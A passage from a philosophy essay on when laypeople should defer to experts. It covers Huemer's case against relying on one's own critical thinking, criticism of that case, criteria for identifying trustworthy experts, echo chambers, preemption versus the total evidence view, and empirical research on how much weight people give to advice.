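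This uncertainty hardly matters for claims she found very unlikely to begin with, since even a ratio of 1.7 would raise her probability only from 2% to 3.4%. It matters much more for claims she was undecided about, because the same ratio would raise it from 50% to 63%. She should also expect the test to overstate how well she spots bad arguments. Experts often settle a dispute because the evidence has become clear, so the losing arguments in her sample may be easier to see through than the bad arguments in disputes that are still open.

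## Huemer's case for trusting experts over one's own reasoning

Someone who can't judge an argument can keep her prior opinion, but deferring to experts would give her a better one if they are right more often than she is. Michael Huemer (2005) argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that experts usually are, and that ordinary people therefore shouldn't try to settle most public controversies by weighing the arguments themselves.

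Huemer has in mind publicly debated questions, such as abortion, gun control, or evolution against creationism, on which many experts have published views that anyone can find. By an expert he means someone who is intelligent, knows a lot about the question and has studied it at length. The person asking is ordinary, with no genius-level IQ and no important evidence that most experts lack. She prefers a true belief to no belief, and no belief to a false one. Huemer gives her three strategies.

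- Credulity: she finds out what a number of experts think, ideally from a poll, and believes what most of them believe. This is deference under a less flattering name.
- Skepticism: she gives up on finding the answer and suspends judgement straight away.
- Critical Thinking: she gathers the arguments and evidence from all sides, assesses them herself, and believes whatever they seem to her to support. If she can't form a clear impression, she suspends judgement.

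Someone who follows the third strategy may read the experts, but only for their reasons. Whether or not those reasons convince her, she gives no weight to the fact that an expert endorsed them. Huemer quotes textbook writers who urge students to make up their own minds in this way. He wonders why this should be good advice, when nobody would tell a friend with chronic stomach pains to ignore the doctors and diagnose himself.

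### The five outcomes

Huemer's argument starts with a choice between two devices that detect whether an object has some property. One is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and you can use only one. You should use the first, or neither if 80% isn't good enough, but never the second. This holds even if the second device is your own eyes. Huemer thinks a layperson's reasoning is like the less accurate device, and he goes through every possible outcome of relying on it.

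| The experts | After Critical Thinking, she | Compared with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | agrees with them | She gains nothing over Credulity |
| Agree | disagrees with them | She is probably the one who is wrong |
| Agree | can't decide | She has probably missed a true belief |
| Are divided | can't decide | She gains nothing over Skepticism |
| Are divided | reaches a definite view | She shouldn't trust it, since better-placed people couldn't settle the question |

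So she should believe the experts when they agree and suspend judgement when they don't. How much agreement she should require depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with missing a truth.

When she disagrees with a consensus, Huemer reasons that any single expert is no more likely to be mistaken than she is, and that the experts as a group are less likely still. How much less likely depends on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose there are five experts, each right 80% of the time, and she goes with the majority. She will be right whenever three, four or all five of them are:

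10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

But if four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right only as often as he is, which is 80% of the time.

The philosopher Finnur Dellsén makes the same point about climate science in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*. In that field, 97% of experts agree that human activity is warming the planet. If a few powerful scientists had proposed this and thousands of others had taken their word for it, the 97% agreement would give a layperson no more reason to believe it than the word of those few. He thinks the consensus deserves trust largely because most climate scientists have assessed the evidence for themselves.

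Independence also affects what a layperson can infer when experts disagree. A hundred independent experts who were each right 80% of the time would almost never split 60 to 40, so if they do, they are probably much less reliable on this question, as Huemer supposes. But if everyone in the field follows one of two leading figures, an even split shows only that the two leaders disagree, and two experts who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of questions. The question may then be easier than the split suggests, although the layperson still can't tell which leader is right.

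### The student's conclusion

Huemer also argues that people who recommend Critical Thinking don't trust it when someone else does it. In his example, a professor wants to know whether there are moral facts but has no time to study the question. A student tells her that he has studied it thoroughly and concluded in favour of non-cognitivism, the view that moral claims don't state facts. The student is sincere, has passed the university's critical thinking course and has done his best to apply what it taught.

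Few people in the professor's position would adopt non-cognitivism on the student's word. But if the techniques aren't reliable enough when an average student uses them for her to believe him, it is hard to see why he should believe himself. He might think he is more reliable than she does. She could then tell him that many students and philosophers have applied the same techniques to the same question and reached conflicting answers, which should lower his confidence as much as hers.

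The student has the arguments in front of him, while the professor has only his report, but this helps him only if he judges such arguments well, which she doubts. Still, her refusal to believe him doesn't show that his method is worthless. Suppose students like him get such questions right 60% of the time, and she started out giving non-cognitivism a 30% chance. His report should raise her credence to about 39%, which is still too low for her to believe his conclusion. If the student also started at 30%, he should be at about 39% too, and not convinced.

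### Using both methods at once

In the example of the two devices, a person can use only one, but a layperson can both consult the experts and study the arguments. Huemer replies that her own impression should count for less than a typical expert's. She therefore has no reason to form one until she has collected the views of all the experts, and by then it would make hardly any difference. More information generally helps an ideal reasoner, but real people tend to give their own impressions too much weight, and he thinks this risk outweighs the tiny benefit of studying the arguments.

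We can check this with his devices. Suppose they make their errors independently, and the object has a 50% chance of having the property. They will agree 56% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 86% of the time. When they disagree, the better device will be right 73% of the time. You should therefore always go with the better device, which makes you right 80% of the time, the same as if you had only that device. The second device only gives you a better idea of how sure to be. That could matter if you need to be 85% sure before you act, so the benefit is somewhat larger than Huemer allows. But the danger is real, because if you side with the second device in half of the disagreements, your accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

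The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), goes further. He defends preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons. He rejects the total evidence view, on which she should weigh the verdict together with those reasons. He uses "authority" to mean someone she is justified in regarding as an expert who judges the subject better than she does and has very likely considered whatever relevant evidence she has.

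His example is Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic and says that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you do the sum yourself and get the same answer, your calculation has made no difference. If you get another answer, you have almost certainly made a mistake. Grundmann thinks the same holds for a layperson's own reasons whenever she faces an authority. She doesn't need them if they lead her to the authority's view, and they have probably misled her if they don't. He supports this with a case much like Christensen's drug experiment.

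This is convincing for Bryan, who is nearly always right and is working from the same numbers as you. If an authority is right only 80% of the time, a layperson's agreement with him can give her further evidence, as the agreement of the two devices did, unless she tends to go wrong on the same questions as he does. Grundmann also argues that giving her own view any weight will worsen her record. Suppose the authority has a credence of 0.55 in some claim and the layperson has 0.1. She trusts him twice as much as herself, so she takes a weighted average of 0.4 and ends up doubting something that he weakly believes. But he is nearly undecided himself, and whether she does worse by doubting the claim depends on whether her doubts contain anything he hasn't already taken into account. Grundmann's definition of an authority makes that unlikely from the start.

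As a compromise, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has proposed following an authority except when one is certain that he is wrong. Grundmann answers with the psychologist David Dunning's research on how people judge their own competence. People feel sure of a judgement when they can give explicit reasons for it, when it comes easily and when it fits what they already believe. None of these is a good sign of accuracy in someone who doesn't know the subject. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for instance, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another with no prize behind it and lets her switch. Switching raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but across several studies an average of 85% of people didn't switch, because the two remaining doors seemed equally good to them.

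Grundmann thinks conspiracy theories often begin with the same sort of mistake. The towers of the World Trade Center took 14 to 16 seconds to collapse, while an object dropped from the top would have taken nine seconds to reach the ground. Someone who does her own research may find the difference so small that she suspects explosives, although engineers' simulations show that the collapse should have taken about that long. Grundmann's account of how amateurs go wrong is plausible, but he doesn't compare people who defer with people who don't. And someone who suspects the engineers of a cover-up won't accept them as authorities, so advising her to defer to authorities won't change her mind.

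### Training, understanding and a thesis that most philosophers reject

Teachers might defend Critical Thinking as training for future experts. Huemer replies that very few philosophy students will or should become philosophers. Even if the practice helps students later, that doesn't make it rational for them to believe their conclusions now.

The philosopher Anand Vaidya (2013) takes the objection further in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*. He argues that if everyone defers wherever there are experts, nobody will develop the skills to replace them, and people will go on believing the majority view only because earlier experts held it. Grundmann sees the same danger but thinks people can defer and still develop their skills. For example, an amateur mathematician can believe a theorem because a mathematician says it is true, while trying to prove it as though he didn't know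 the answer. The amateur can also compare his own verdicts with the expert's to see whether he is improving. Dellsén adds that people should stop deferring once others consult them as experts, because their independent judgement makes the consensus more reliable for everyone else.

Huemer also considers two things people may want from their beliefs besides truth, that they be reasonable and that they amount to knowledge. An ordinary person has no reason to expect her own conclusions to be more reasonable than the experts'. If the experts are reliable, she can gain knowledge by trusting them, and if they aren't, she probably isn't reliable either.

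Huemer doesn't discuss understanding, which later writers have treated as the main reason to think for oneself. In Matheson's *Why Think for Yourself?* (2022), a logic student named Dana accepts one of De Morgan's rules because her professor says it is valid. She already knows the rule is valid, but one night she works it through and comes to understand why it must be.

Matheson thinks Dana is also better prepared for new evidence. He contrasts her with Bill, who believes on a reliable person's word that butter is healthier than margarine. When Bill hears that a group of studies was seriously flawed, he can't tell whether his belief depended on them without going back to ask. Even a failed attempt to reason through a question can help, by showing someone what the debate is about and teaching her some humility. But Matheson still thinks that if Dana's reasoning had led her to reject the rule,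 she should have kept believing her professor. He objects only to "mere deference", in which people take the expert's answer and never think about the question.

Dellsén doubts that understanding requires even this much independence. A student can follow her teacher's derivation and learn how the rate at which Covid-19 spreads depends on the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. She has to work to see how the steps fit together, but she never has to decide for herself whether the teacher is right. That seems correct for a derivation the teacher explains well. In harder cases people may need to test a claim before they can see why it is true, but like the amateur mathematician, they can do this without basing their beliefs on the result.

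Another problem for Huemer is that most experts on reasoning, including professors of logic and epistemology, favour Critical Thinking. Someone who follows his advice and defers to them will conclude that she shouldn't follow it. If she instead judges his argument on its merits and finds it convincing, she has used Critical Thinking to conclude that she shouldn't use it.

Huemer answers that he is writing for philosophers, not laypeople. Philosophers can't defer to expert opinion about his thesis until enough of them have assessed it, and if they accept it, they can pass it on to everyone else. This is consistent, but laypeople have to wait. Some fifteen years later, Dellsén could name only "at least a handful of philosophers" with positions of this kind. Meanwhile, a layperson doesn't need a theory of expertise to see that doctors diagnose stomach pains better than patients do. She has more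 reason to hesitate where she has never been able to observe how well the experts perform.

### Biased experts and able amateurs

Huemer allows two exceptions. One is private questions, such as decisions in one's own life, on which no expert has published an opinion. The other is questions that aren't hard to settle by Critical Thinking but that many experts haven't seriously tried to settle that way, perhaps because of bias. Intelligence may not protect them from bias, since clever people can use it to rationalise what they would like to believe, as Hilary Kornblith has argued.

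A layperson can use this exception only with good reason to think that the experts are worse than ordinary people at assessing the question fairly, or that they generally haven't tried. The possibility of bias isn't enough. Sagan's complaint that Velikovsky's critics seemed not to have read him carefully might look like a good reason, but most readers of Velikovsky still couldn't use the exception, because the chronology of the ancient Near East is hard to judge even for someone who tries.

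The economist David Friedman, in a blog post replying to Huemer, argues that experts are usually biased on controversial questions. An academic who takes an unpopular position on gun control, abortion or climate change may suffer socially or professionally. Virologists would rather not believe, or have anyone else believe, that research like theirs caused the Covid pandemic. If most people trusted the experts, partisans would have more reason to control who counts as an expert by influencing research funds, promotions and publication.

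Friedman would instead read able people on each side and discard those who argue dishonestly or incompetently. Suppose a writer claims that the death penalty doesn't deter murder because American states that have it have more murders. If he never considers that a high murder rate might lead a state to keep the death penalty, a reader can dismiss him without knowing any criminology. Grundmann would permit some of this, because preemption excludes only a layperson's reasons about the subject itself. A layperson can still notice a logical fallacy, a bribe or the reaction of an expert's colleagues. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued in leading journals that no virus causes AIDS, but a layperson could discount his claim because his colleagues had considered and rejected his arguments.

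In the comments under the post, Huemer agreed that Friedman should think such questions through for himself, but said that very few people are like him and that the great majority would "mess it up". Friedman accepts that he was writing for smart people and Huemer for ordinary ones. This distinction fits the paper's original assumptions, which exclude anyone with exceptional abilities, but it is risky as practical advice. If Dunning is right, many people who consider themselves exceptions will be mistaken. Intelligence is also only one of the experts' three advantages, and a clever reader usually lacks their knowledge and years of study.

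To show that credentials don't settle which experts to trust, Friedman cited the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman, who, by Friedman's account, agreed with other economists that minimum wages reduce employment until he became a left-wing public intellectual. Huemer pointed out that Friedman had appealed to what most economists think and to a reason for discounting one who disagrees, without presenting any of the economics. That approach is closer to Credulity than to Critical Thinking.

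Friedman's objection about bias is incomplete because laypeople also take sides on gun control and climate change, and he gives no evidence that they are less biased than the people who study them. His stronger objection is that one expert rarely covers a whole controversy. A climatologist knows far more than Friedman does about future temperatures, but may have no special knowledge of how carbon dioxide affects crops or what cutting emissions would cost. Huemer agreed, and said he had mainly meant whether the planet is warming and why. So a layperson should divide a controversy into parts and defer on each part to the people who study it. She then has to put the parts together herself, unless someone specializes in that too.

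### Questions of value

Some parts of a controversy may have no experts. Vaidya thinks the comparison with medicine fails here. Diagnosis is largely a matter of fact, and a patient can usually see whether the treatment worked. Researchers can find out whether stricter gun laws reduce accidental deaths, but someone also has to decide how much liberty is worth giving up for greater safety. It is unclear who would count as an expert on that, or how a layperson would recognise one. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that even philosophers with doctorates in ethics judged moral cases differently depending on the order in which they read them.

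Vaidya concludes that Huemer's argument faces a dilemma. If there are no experts on values, the argument doesn't apply to questions about values. If there are, they disagree about anything still controversial, and following the argument would mean suspending judgement on many moral and political issues. He finds this unacceptable because a person's values are part of who she is.

Huemer could accept the second alternative, since he already recommends Skepticism about gun control. But this makes his conclusion less striking. Evolution is the only one of his three opening examples on which he says the experts agree. On the other two, he is in effect advising people not to have an opinion, and voters still have to choose between candidates who have one.

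More broadly, Vaidya objects that Huemer treats critical thinking as valuable only for how often it gives the right answer. He thinks people also use it to form a "critical identity", a set of values and methods with which they assess policies. For example, a feminist may ask how an abortion law would affect women, and a Marxist may ask how a flat tax would affect different classes. But the effects of a tax are largely a question of fact, which an economist will usually answer better than an amateur. A critical identity explains why someone asks that question but doesn't give her a reason to prefer her own answer.

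He also argues that democracies need their citizens' assent, and that people can't give it without some critical thinking. People assent, in his sense, when they understand an argument's premises, think the premises support the conclusion, and freely believe the conclusion on that basis. But deference can meet all three conditions. Someone may understand that nearly all climate scientists believe humans are warming the planet, think this agreement makes the claim very probable, and freely believe it for that reason.

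She needs some judgement to do this, and several critics think Huemer overlooks that. Vaidya says that deciding when to defer, and to whom, is critical thinking, an objection that Juho Ritola developed at length in 2012. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013), a paper for a conference at the University of Windsor, also objects that Huemer treats critical thinking as rejecting all reliance on authority. The dispute is mostly about what "critical thinking" means. Huemer uses the term for what people do when they give an expert's opinion no weight, and someone who chooses her experts carefully and then believes them is doing most of what he recommends.

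The Windsor paper also criticizes Huemer's idea of responsibility as too individualistic. He asks only which method will give an individual the most true beliefs, but other people may benefit from her thinking even when she doesn't. Vaidya points out that a novice sometimes finds a counterexample that experts have missed. That gives her a good reason to work through the arguments and tell an expert what she finds, but not to believe she is right before the expert has answered, because when novices think they have found a mistake, it will usually be their own.

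## Choosing experts and weighing their word

A layperson has to decide who the experts are before she can believe what most of them believe. Ritola (2012) uses this point to object to Huemer in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*. Ritola argues that Credulity is reasonable only if the layperson has good grounds for trusting the people she believes, and that finding those grounds takes Critical Thinking. So if reasonable Credulity is responsible, the Critical Thinking it requires must be too. Vaidya adds that when nobody has polled the experts, the layperson also has to work out for herself what most of them think.

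Huemer can accept most of this, since someone who chooses her experts carefully is still deferring to them. But the objection still matters, because deference helps only people who can identify the experts. If genuine experts are right 80% of the time, impostors 40%, and a layperson reasoning for herself 60%, she does better by deferring only if she picks genuine experts more than half the time. If impostors fool her as easily as bad arguments do, she will make the same mistakes when choosing whom to trust.

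### Judging people instead of arguments

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who doesn't trust her own opinions on a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to answer new questions about it. Being slightly less ignorant than others or having a reputation for expertise isn't enough. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson similarly wants citizens to be able to judge policies that depend on science they can't assess. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use, and most have a counterpart among Anderson's criteria.

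| Goldman's evidence | Anderson's counterpart | Must the novice judge the arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Whether the expert answers objections | Partly: she judges whether there is a reply, not whether it is true |
| Agreement from other experts | A consensus of trustworthy experts | No, but she needs to know how independent they are |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Degrees, publications, citations, prizes | No |
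| Interests and biases | Conflicts of interest, past dishonesty | No |
| Track record of right answers | No direct counterpart | No, if anyone can see how things turned out |

The arguments are the hardest of these to use, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. But she can still watch two experts debate. If one replies to every point and the other never does, she can infer that the first probably knows more, without judging whether the replies are correct.

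In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of intermediate forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't answered. But if he had said, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles and so couldn't be ancestors of whales, she would have had to count that as an answer.

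That makes this evidence easy to fake, since the denier only needs something that sounds like a reply. Goldman also warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly an expert responds, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is. Watching debates therefore does little to expose fluent cranks, though it can expose lazy ones. Velikovsky's side replied to its critics, for example, and the young Alexander found the replies convincing.

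A layperson can check credentials without judging the arguments. Anderson ranks people from laypeople, through science graduates and people with doctorates in other fields, up to active researchers in the field and the leaders whose work the others build on. On a technical subject such as climate science, she doesn't count a doctorate in an unrelated science as expertise. Goldman points out that a credential is another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have learned the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. A school of astrology could award doctorates and publish a peer-reviewed journal on the same basis. Credentials can overstate expertise even in a respectable profession. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their qualifications suggested.

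### Counting heads

The novice can count how many experts agree, but it is harder to know what their agreement is worth. Suppose she learns that an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H, and then that another expert, Y, believes it too. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)]

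The left-hand fraction is the value of X's belief on its own, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities on the right are 1, so Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that the same is true of less devoted followers. If Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong, the fraction is still 1. Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong.

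Suppose X's belief alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises an undecided novice's confidence to 80%. If Y endorses 90% of X's correct claims and 45% of his mistakes, Y's agreement doubles her odds and raises her confidence to 89%. Y can be useful in this way without investigating the question from scratch. He can start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only once he has found answers to them.

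A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't think a novice should side with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. But a novice usually can't tell who depends on whom. Two scientists who have never met may both have learned a mistake from the same teacher. And anyone can fake a consensus by collecting signatures from people with doctorates in unrelated fields. Anderson advises novices to look for surveys, literature reviews and reports by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, and to check whether a survey asked loaded questions or used an unrepresentative sample. These checks expose a crudely faked consensus, but not an error that everyone in a field shares.

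### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues looked at economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

We can use these figures to estimate how informative a company-funded study is. Suppose that 38% of the drugs deserved an unfavourable verdict and that both groups studied a similar mix. Even if the companies' researchers never criticised a good drug, they must have failed to criticise about 87% of the bad ones. So when a company-funded study doesn't criticise a drug, the likelihood ratio in the drug's favour is at most 1.15, which is very little evidence that the drug is good. The ratio could be higher if companies mostly paid for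 studies of their better drugs.

Experts can hide who pays them, and opponents can accuse an honest expert of bias. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its findings to attract funding. A novice can't detect this bias by comparing experts within the field, because they all have it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them even if they can't judge an expert's answer when it is given, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be obvious to everyone later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who doesn't know why his car won't start can tell whether the mechanic got it going. Once novices have identified a few experts this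 way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

A dishonest forecaster can fake a track record too. He writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, he writes only to those who received the right prediction, and splits them in half again. After five weeks, 32 people have seen him get five predictions right in a row. The trick is much harder when there are many possible answers, because a guess would almost certainly fail. Goldman gives the example of landing a spacecraft on the Moon. But a novice often can't get hold of a track record. A juror can't research the past performance of the expert witnesses, and many of the most disputed questions have never had outcomes that everyone could see.

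Anderson thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply her criteria to global warming. This is plausible, because many scientific bodies have published statements on the subject. It is much less plausible that the criteria are easy to apply to a new vaccine in an emergency, when little research has been published. Anderson tells laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, but a parent still has to decide whether to have a child vaccinated. Some of her criteria are also hard to apply in any field. For example, a novice who wants to find out whether a scientist persistently misrepresents his opponents has to read and understand those opponents.

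Even on global warming, Anderson reports a gap between the scientific consensus and American public opinion. She blames misleading news coverage, people's tendency to live among those who agree with them, and cultural cognition, the tendency to judge evidence and experts partly by the values of one's own group. So laypeople may be able to apply the criteria but not want to.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that such criteria are useful guides, but denies that they can rescue someone who has no idea which experts to trust, because using them for that purpose would itself take expertise. Citation counts, for example, help only a person who already knows which journals matter. He compares using the criteria this way to the mistake specialists make when they pass judgement on someone else's field. If Levy is right, the criteria mainly improve the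 judgement of people who already trust roughly the right institutions.

### Growing up with the wrong authorities

Suppose a woman belongs to a community that believes doctors use vaccines to harm people. The community runs its own schools, and its healers hold certificates from its own college. She applies the criteria conscientiously. The people she regards as experts have credentials and agree with one another. Doctors outside the community have an obvious financial interest, and she can cite the cancer-drug study to show how drug companies' money affects research. She has heard the doctors' arguments only from people who went on to refute them.

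C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes two situations she could be in. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear from outsiders, and hearing from them may be enough to burst it. In an echo chamber, people hear from outsiders but have learned to distrust them. If the healers have told her that every doctor will call vaccines safe, whatever the truth, then hearing a doctor say so has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for her. It may even strengthen her trust in the healers, because they predicted it.

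Lackey uses cases like this against preemption. If the healers' verdict has to replace the woman's own reasoning about vaccines, she loses one way of discovering that they are wrong. Grundmann accepts that preemption can't guarantee protection from mistaken authorities. Someone who deferred to the official biologists in Stalin's Soviet Union, for example, would have followed them in rejecting genetics. But he doubts that laypeople there would have seen through the fraud by reasoning about heredity themselves. Trained biologists could, and his rule doesn't apply to them. A scientist shouldn't simply defer to a better one, because scientists look for new evidence and the better one may not have seen all of it.

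Grundmann is probably right that few laypeople would reason their way out, though he offers no data. But even a rare escape can matter a great deal to the people around the one who gets out. The woman's best chance among Goldman's five kinds of evidence is a track record that the healers can't control. If they promise that their remedy prevents measles, and children who took it keep catching measles, she can see this without trusting a doctor. Refusal would instead leave her with whatever prior she grew up with.

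Nguyen thinks someone like her would have to set aside her beliefs about whom to trust and give all sources a fresh hearing. He doesn't expect arguments alone to bring this about. His example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white-nationalist family and was being groomed to lead the movement. At college, a Jewish fellow student invited Black to his Sabbath dinners, and over time Black gave up the ideology. We can't tell from one case how often this works, but plausibly someone who has learned to distrust outsiders would need a reason to trust one of them before she could learn from them.

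### Should an expert's verdict replace your reasons?

A layperson who has found a genuine expert may still have reasons of her own about the question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed an argument in the 1980s for setting such reasons aside, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Zagzebski holds that the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing" it. Grundmann took his argument about track records from Raz and Zagzebski. He argues that if the layperson gives her own reasons any weight, they will sometimes lead her to reject the view of an authority who is more reliable than she is.

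Lackey, who holds the total evidence view, answers that the layperson could keep her own reasons but give the authority so much weight that her reasons never change her conclusion. Grundmann calls this ad hoc. He says the weight should reflect how much more trustworthy the authority is than the layperson, and that her reasons will then sometimes outweigh the authority's view, as in his example of an authority with a credence of 0.55.

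The two devices from Huemer's argument show that Lackey's answer can work without special pleading. An expert who is right 80% of the time can stand in for the better device, and a layperson who is right 60% of the time for the other. If the layperson starts undecided, the expert's verdict gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of his answer, and her own view can only multiply or divide those odds by 1.5. She therefore ends up 86% sure of his answer if she agrees with it and 73% sure if she doesn't. This gives both views the weight they deserve, and hers could reverse his only on a question where she was more reliable than he was, in which case it should.

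Raz's argument therefore shows that her own view should hardly ever change which answer she accepts, but it gives her no reason to ignore that view entirely.

### The undercutting argument

Another argument, which Grundmann developed with Jan Constantin, depends on a distinction between two ways new information can count against a belief. Suppose a vase looks red to someone. If a friend tells her the vase is white, she has a reason to think it isn't red, which she can weigh against what she sees. If he tells her instead that a red lamp is shining on it, he hasn't said what colour it is, but she can no longer use its appearance as evidence. Philosophers call this second kind of information an undercutting defeater.

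Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's verdict undercuts a layperson's own reasons in a similar way, because she has grounds to believe that the authority's judgement is the rational one and that the authority has already considered her evidence. Her own reasons are then of no more use to her than her own attempt at Bryan's sum.

This answers another of Lackey's complaints, that preemption is obscure because people normally add new evidence to old evidence instead of discarding the old. Everyone accepts that the red lamp makes the vase's appearance unusable as evidence, so it is not especially mysterious that an authority could do the same to a layperson's reasons. But the argument assumes that a belief becomes irrational when someone has good evidence that her reasoning was bad, even if her reasoning was perfect. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson reject this assumption, and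 Grundmann acknowledges that he relies on it without fully defending it.

The argument also doesn't account for the fact that her agreement can make her surer of the authority's verdict, as with the two devices, even when they share all their evidence. If two accountants add up the same column of figures and get the same total, the owner has more reason to trust it, because they probably wouldn't both have made the same mistake.

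Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, collects several other objections from supporters of the total evidence view, then applies them to computers. One is that authorities aren't omniscient, so a layperson may have a reason that the authority hasn't considered. Grundmann's definition of an authority protects his view from this objection, but it also means that preemption doesn't apply when a patient has forgotten to mention an allergy, since the doctor hasn't considered it.

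Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy object that preemption makes a person's belief rest on the authority alone, even when she has good reasons of her own. Suppose a woman has read several trials showing that a drug works, and then her doctor says so too. If she now believes it only because of him, and he turns out to be a fraud, she seems to have no reason left to believe it. Grundmann can reply that she sets her own reasons aside only while the doctor counts as an authority, and can use them again once he is exposed. In most cases, he says, she could also turn to other authorities. She can return to her own reasons if she still remembers the trials, but someone who has deferred for twenty years may no longer have any to return to.

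### When the difference matters

If the expert is right 80% of the time and the layperson 60%, preemption would leave her 80% sure of his answer whether or not she agrees with it. The total evidence view would make her 86% sure when she agrees and 73% sure when she disagrees. This difference can change what she should do. Suppose the expert recommends a treatment that will give her an extra year of good health if he is right and take away three if he is wrong. The treatment is worth having only if she is more than 75% sure he is right. She gains an average of 0.20 years per recommendation if she always follows his advice, and 0.24 if she follows it only when she agrees.

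But this depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose she tends to get the same questions wrong as the expert. She gets the right answer on 65% of the questions he gets right, but on only 40% of those he gets wrong, so she is still right 60% of the time overall. Her credence in his answer should then be 81% if she agrees and 78% if she doesn't. She should take the treatment either way, so no other policy would serve her better than always deferring.

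If she were equally likely to agree with him whether he was right or wrong, both figures would be 80%. Her opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and add nothing, like the agreement of Goldman's follower or the approval of the novice who finds every argument flawless. Preemption is then exactly right, for the same reason that refusal is right when one can't tell good arguments from bad. In other cases the total evidence view is more accurate, provided people can give their own opinions the small weight they deserve.

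### How much weight people give themselves

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, Huemer predicts that people will give their own impressions too much weight. Psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) tested something close to this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's estimate and let them revise their own. On average, people gave roughly 70% of the weight to their own estimate and 30% to the adviser's. They also judged advisers quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

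For example, someone might guess that the Suez Canal opened in 1850 and hear another guess of 1880. It opened in 1869. The average of the two guesses, 1865, is four years out. If she gives her own guess 70% of the weight, she arrives at 1859, which is ten years out. Extra weight on her own guess could help in a single case, but when the two people are about equally good at guessing, it makes their combined estimates less accurate over many questions.

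Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often kept their own estimate unchanged, sometimes took the midpoint between the two estimates and occasionally switched to the other person's answer. The 30% shift is an average of these different responses. Most participants would have been more accurate if they had always taken the midpoint, so they weren't good at telling when to keep their own estimate.

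The pattern has held up well. Phoebe Bailey and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* and found that people gave advice an average weight of 39%, more than in the early experiments but still less than half.

These results support Huemer only indirectly, because the advisers in such experiments are often ordinary people rather than experts. People give more weight to advisers they consider better, but they may not give them enough. A calculation shows how much would be enough. Suppose an expert's estimates of a date are typically off by 10 years and a layperson's by 20, and that their errors are independent and fall on both sides of the true date.

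| Weight on her own estimate | Typical error of the result |
|---|---|
| 0% (she defers completely) | 10.0 years |
| 20% (the best possible) | 8.9 years |
| 40% | 10.0 years |
| 61% (the average in the meta-analysis) | 12.8 years |
| 100% (she ignores the expert) | 20.0 years |

If she weighs the two estimates perfectly, she improves on the expert's answer by about a year, but she would do better to copy his answer than to give her own estimate more than 40% of the weight. An ordinary person who treated the expert as she treats other advisers would give her own estimate well over 40%.

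### Clinicians and formulas

Research on clinical judgement comes closer to Huemer's question. Here a doctor or psychologist is in the layperson's position, and may have to decide whether to follow a statistical formula that usually predicts better than they do. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, William Grove and colleagues (2000) collected 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions about health or behaviour with those of a formula or other fixed rule. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies, the two were about equally good in 65, and the professionals were clearly better in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reviewed 56 years of such research and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall.

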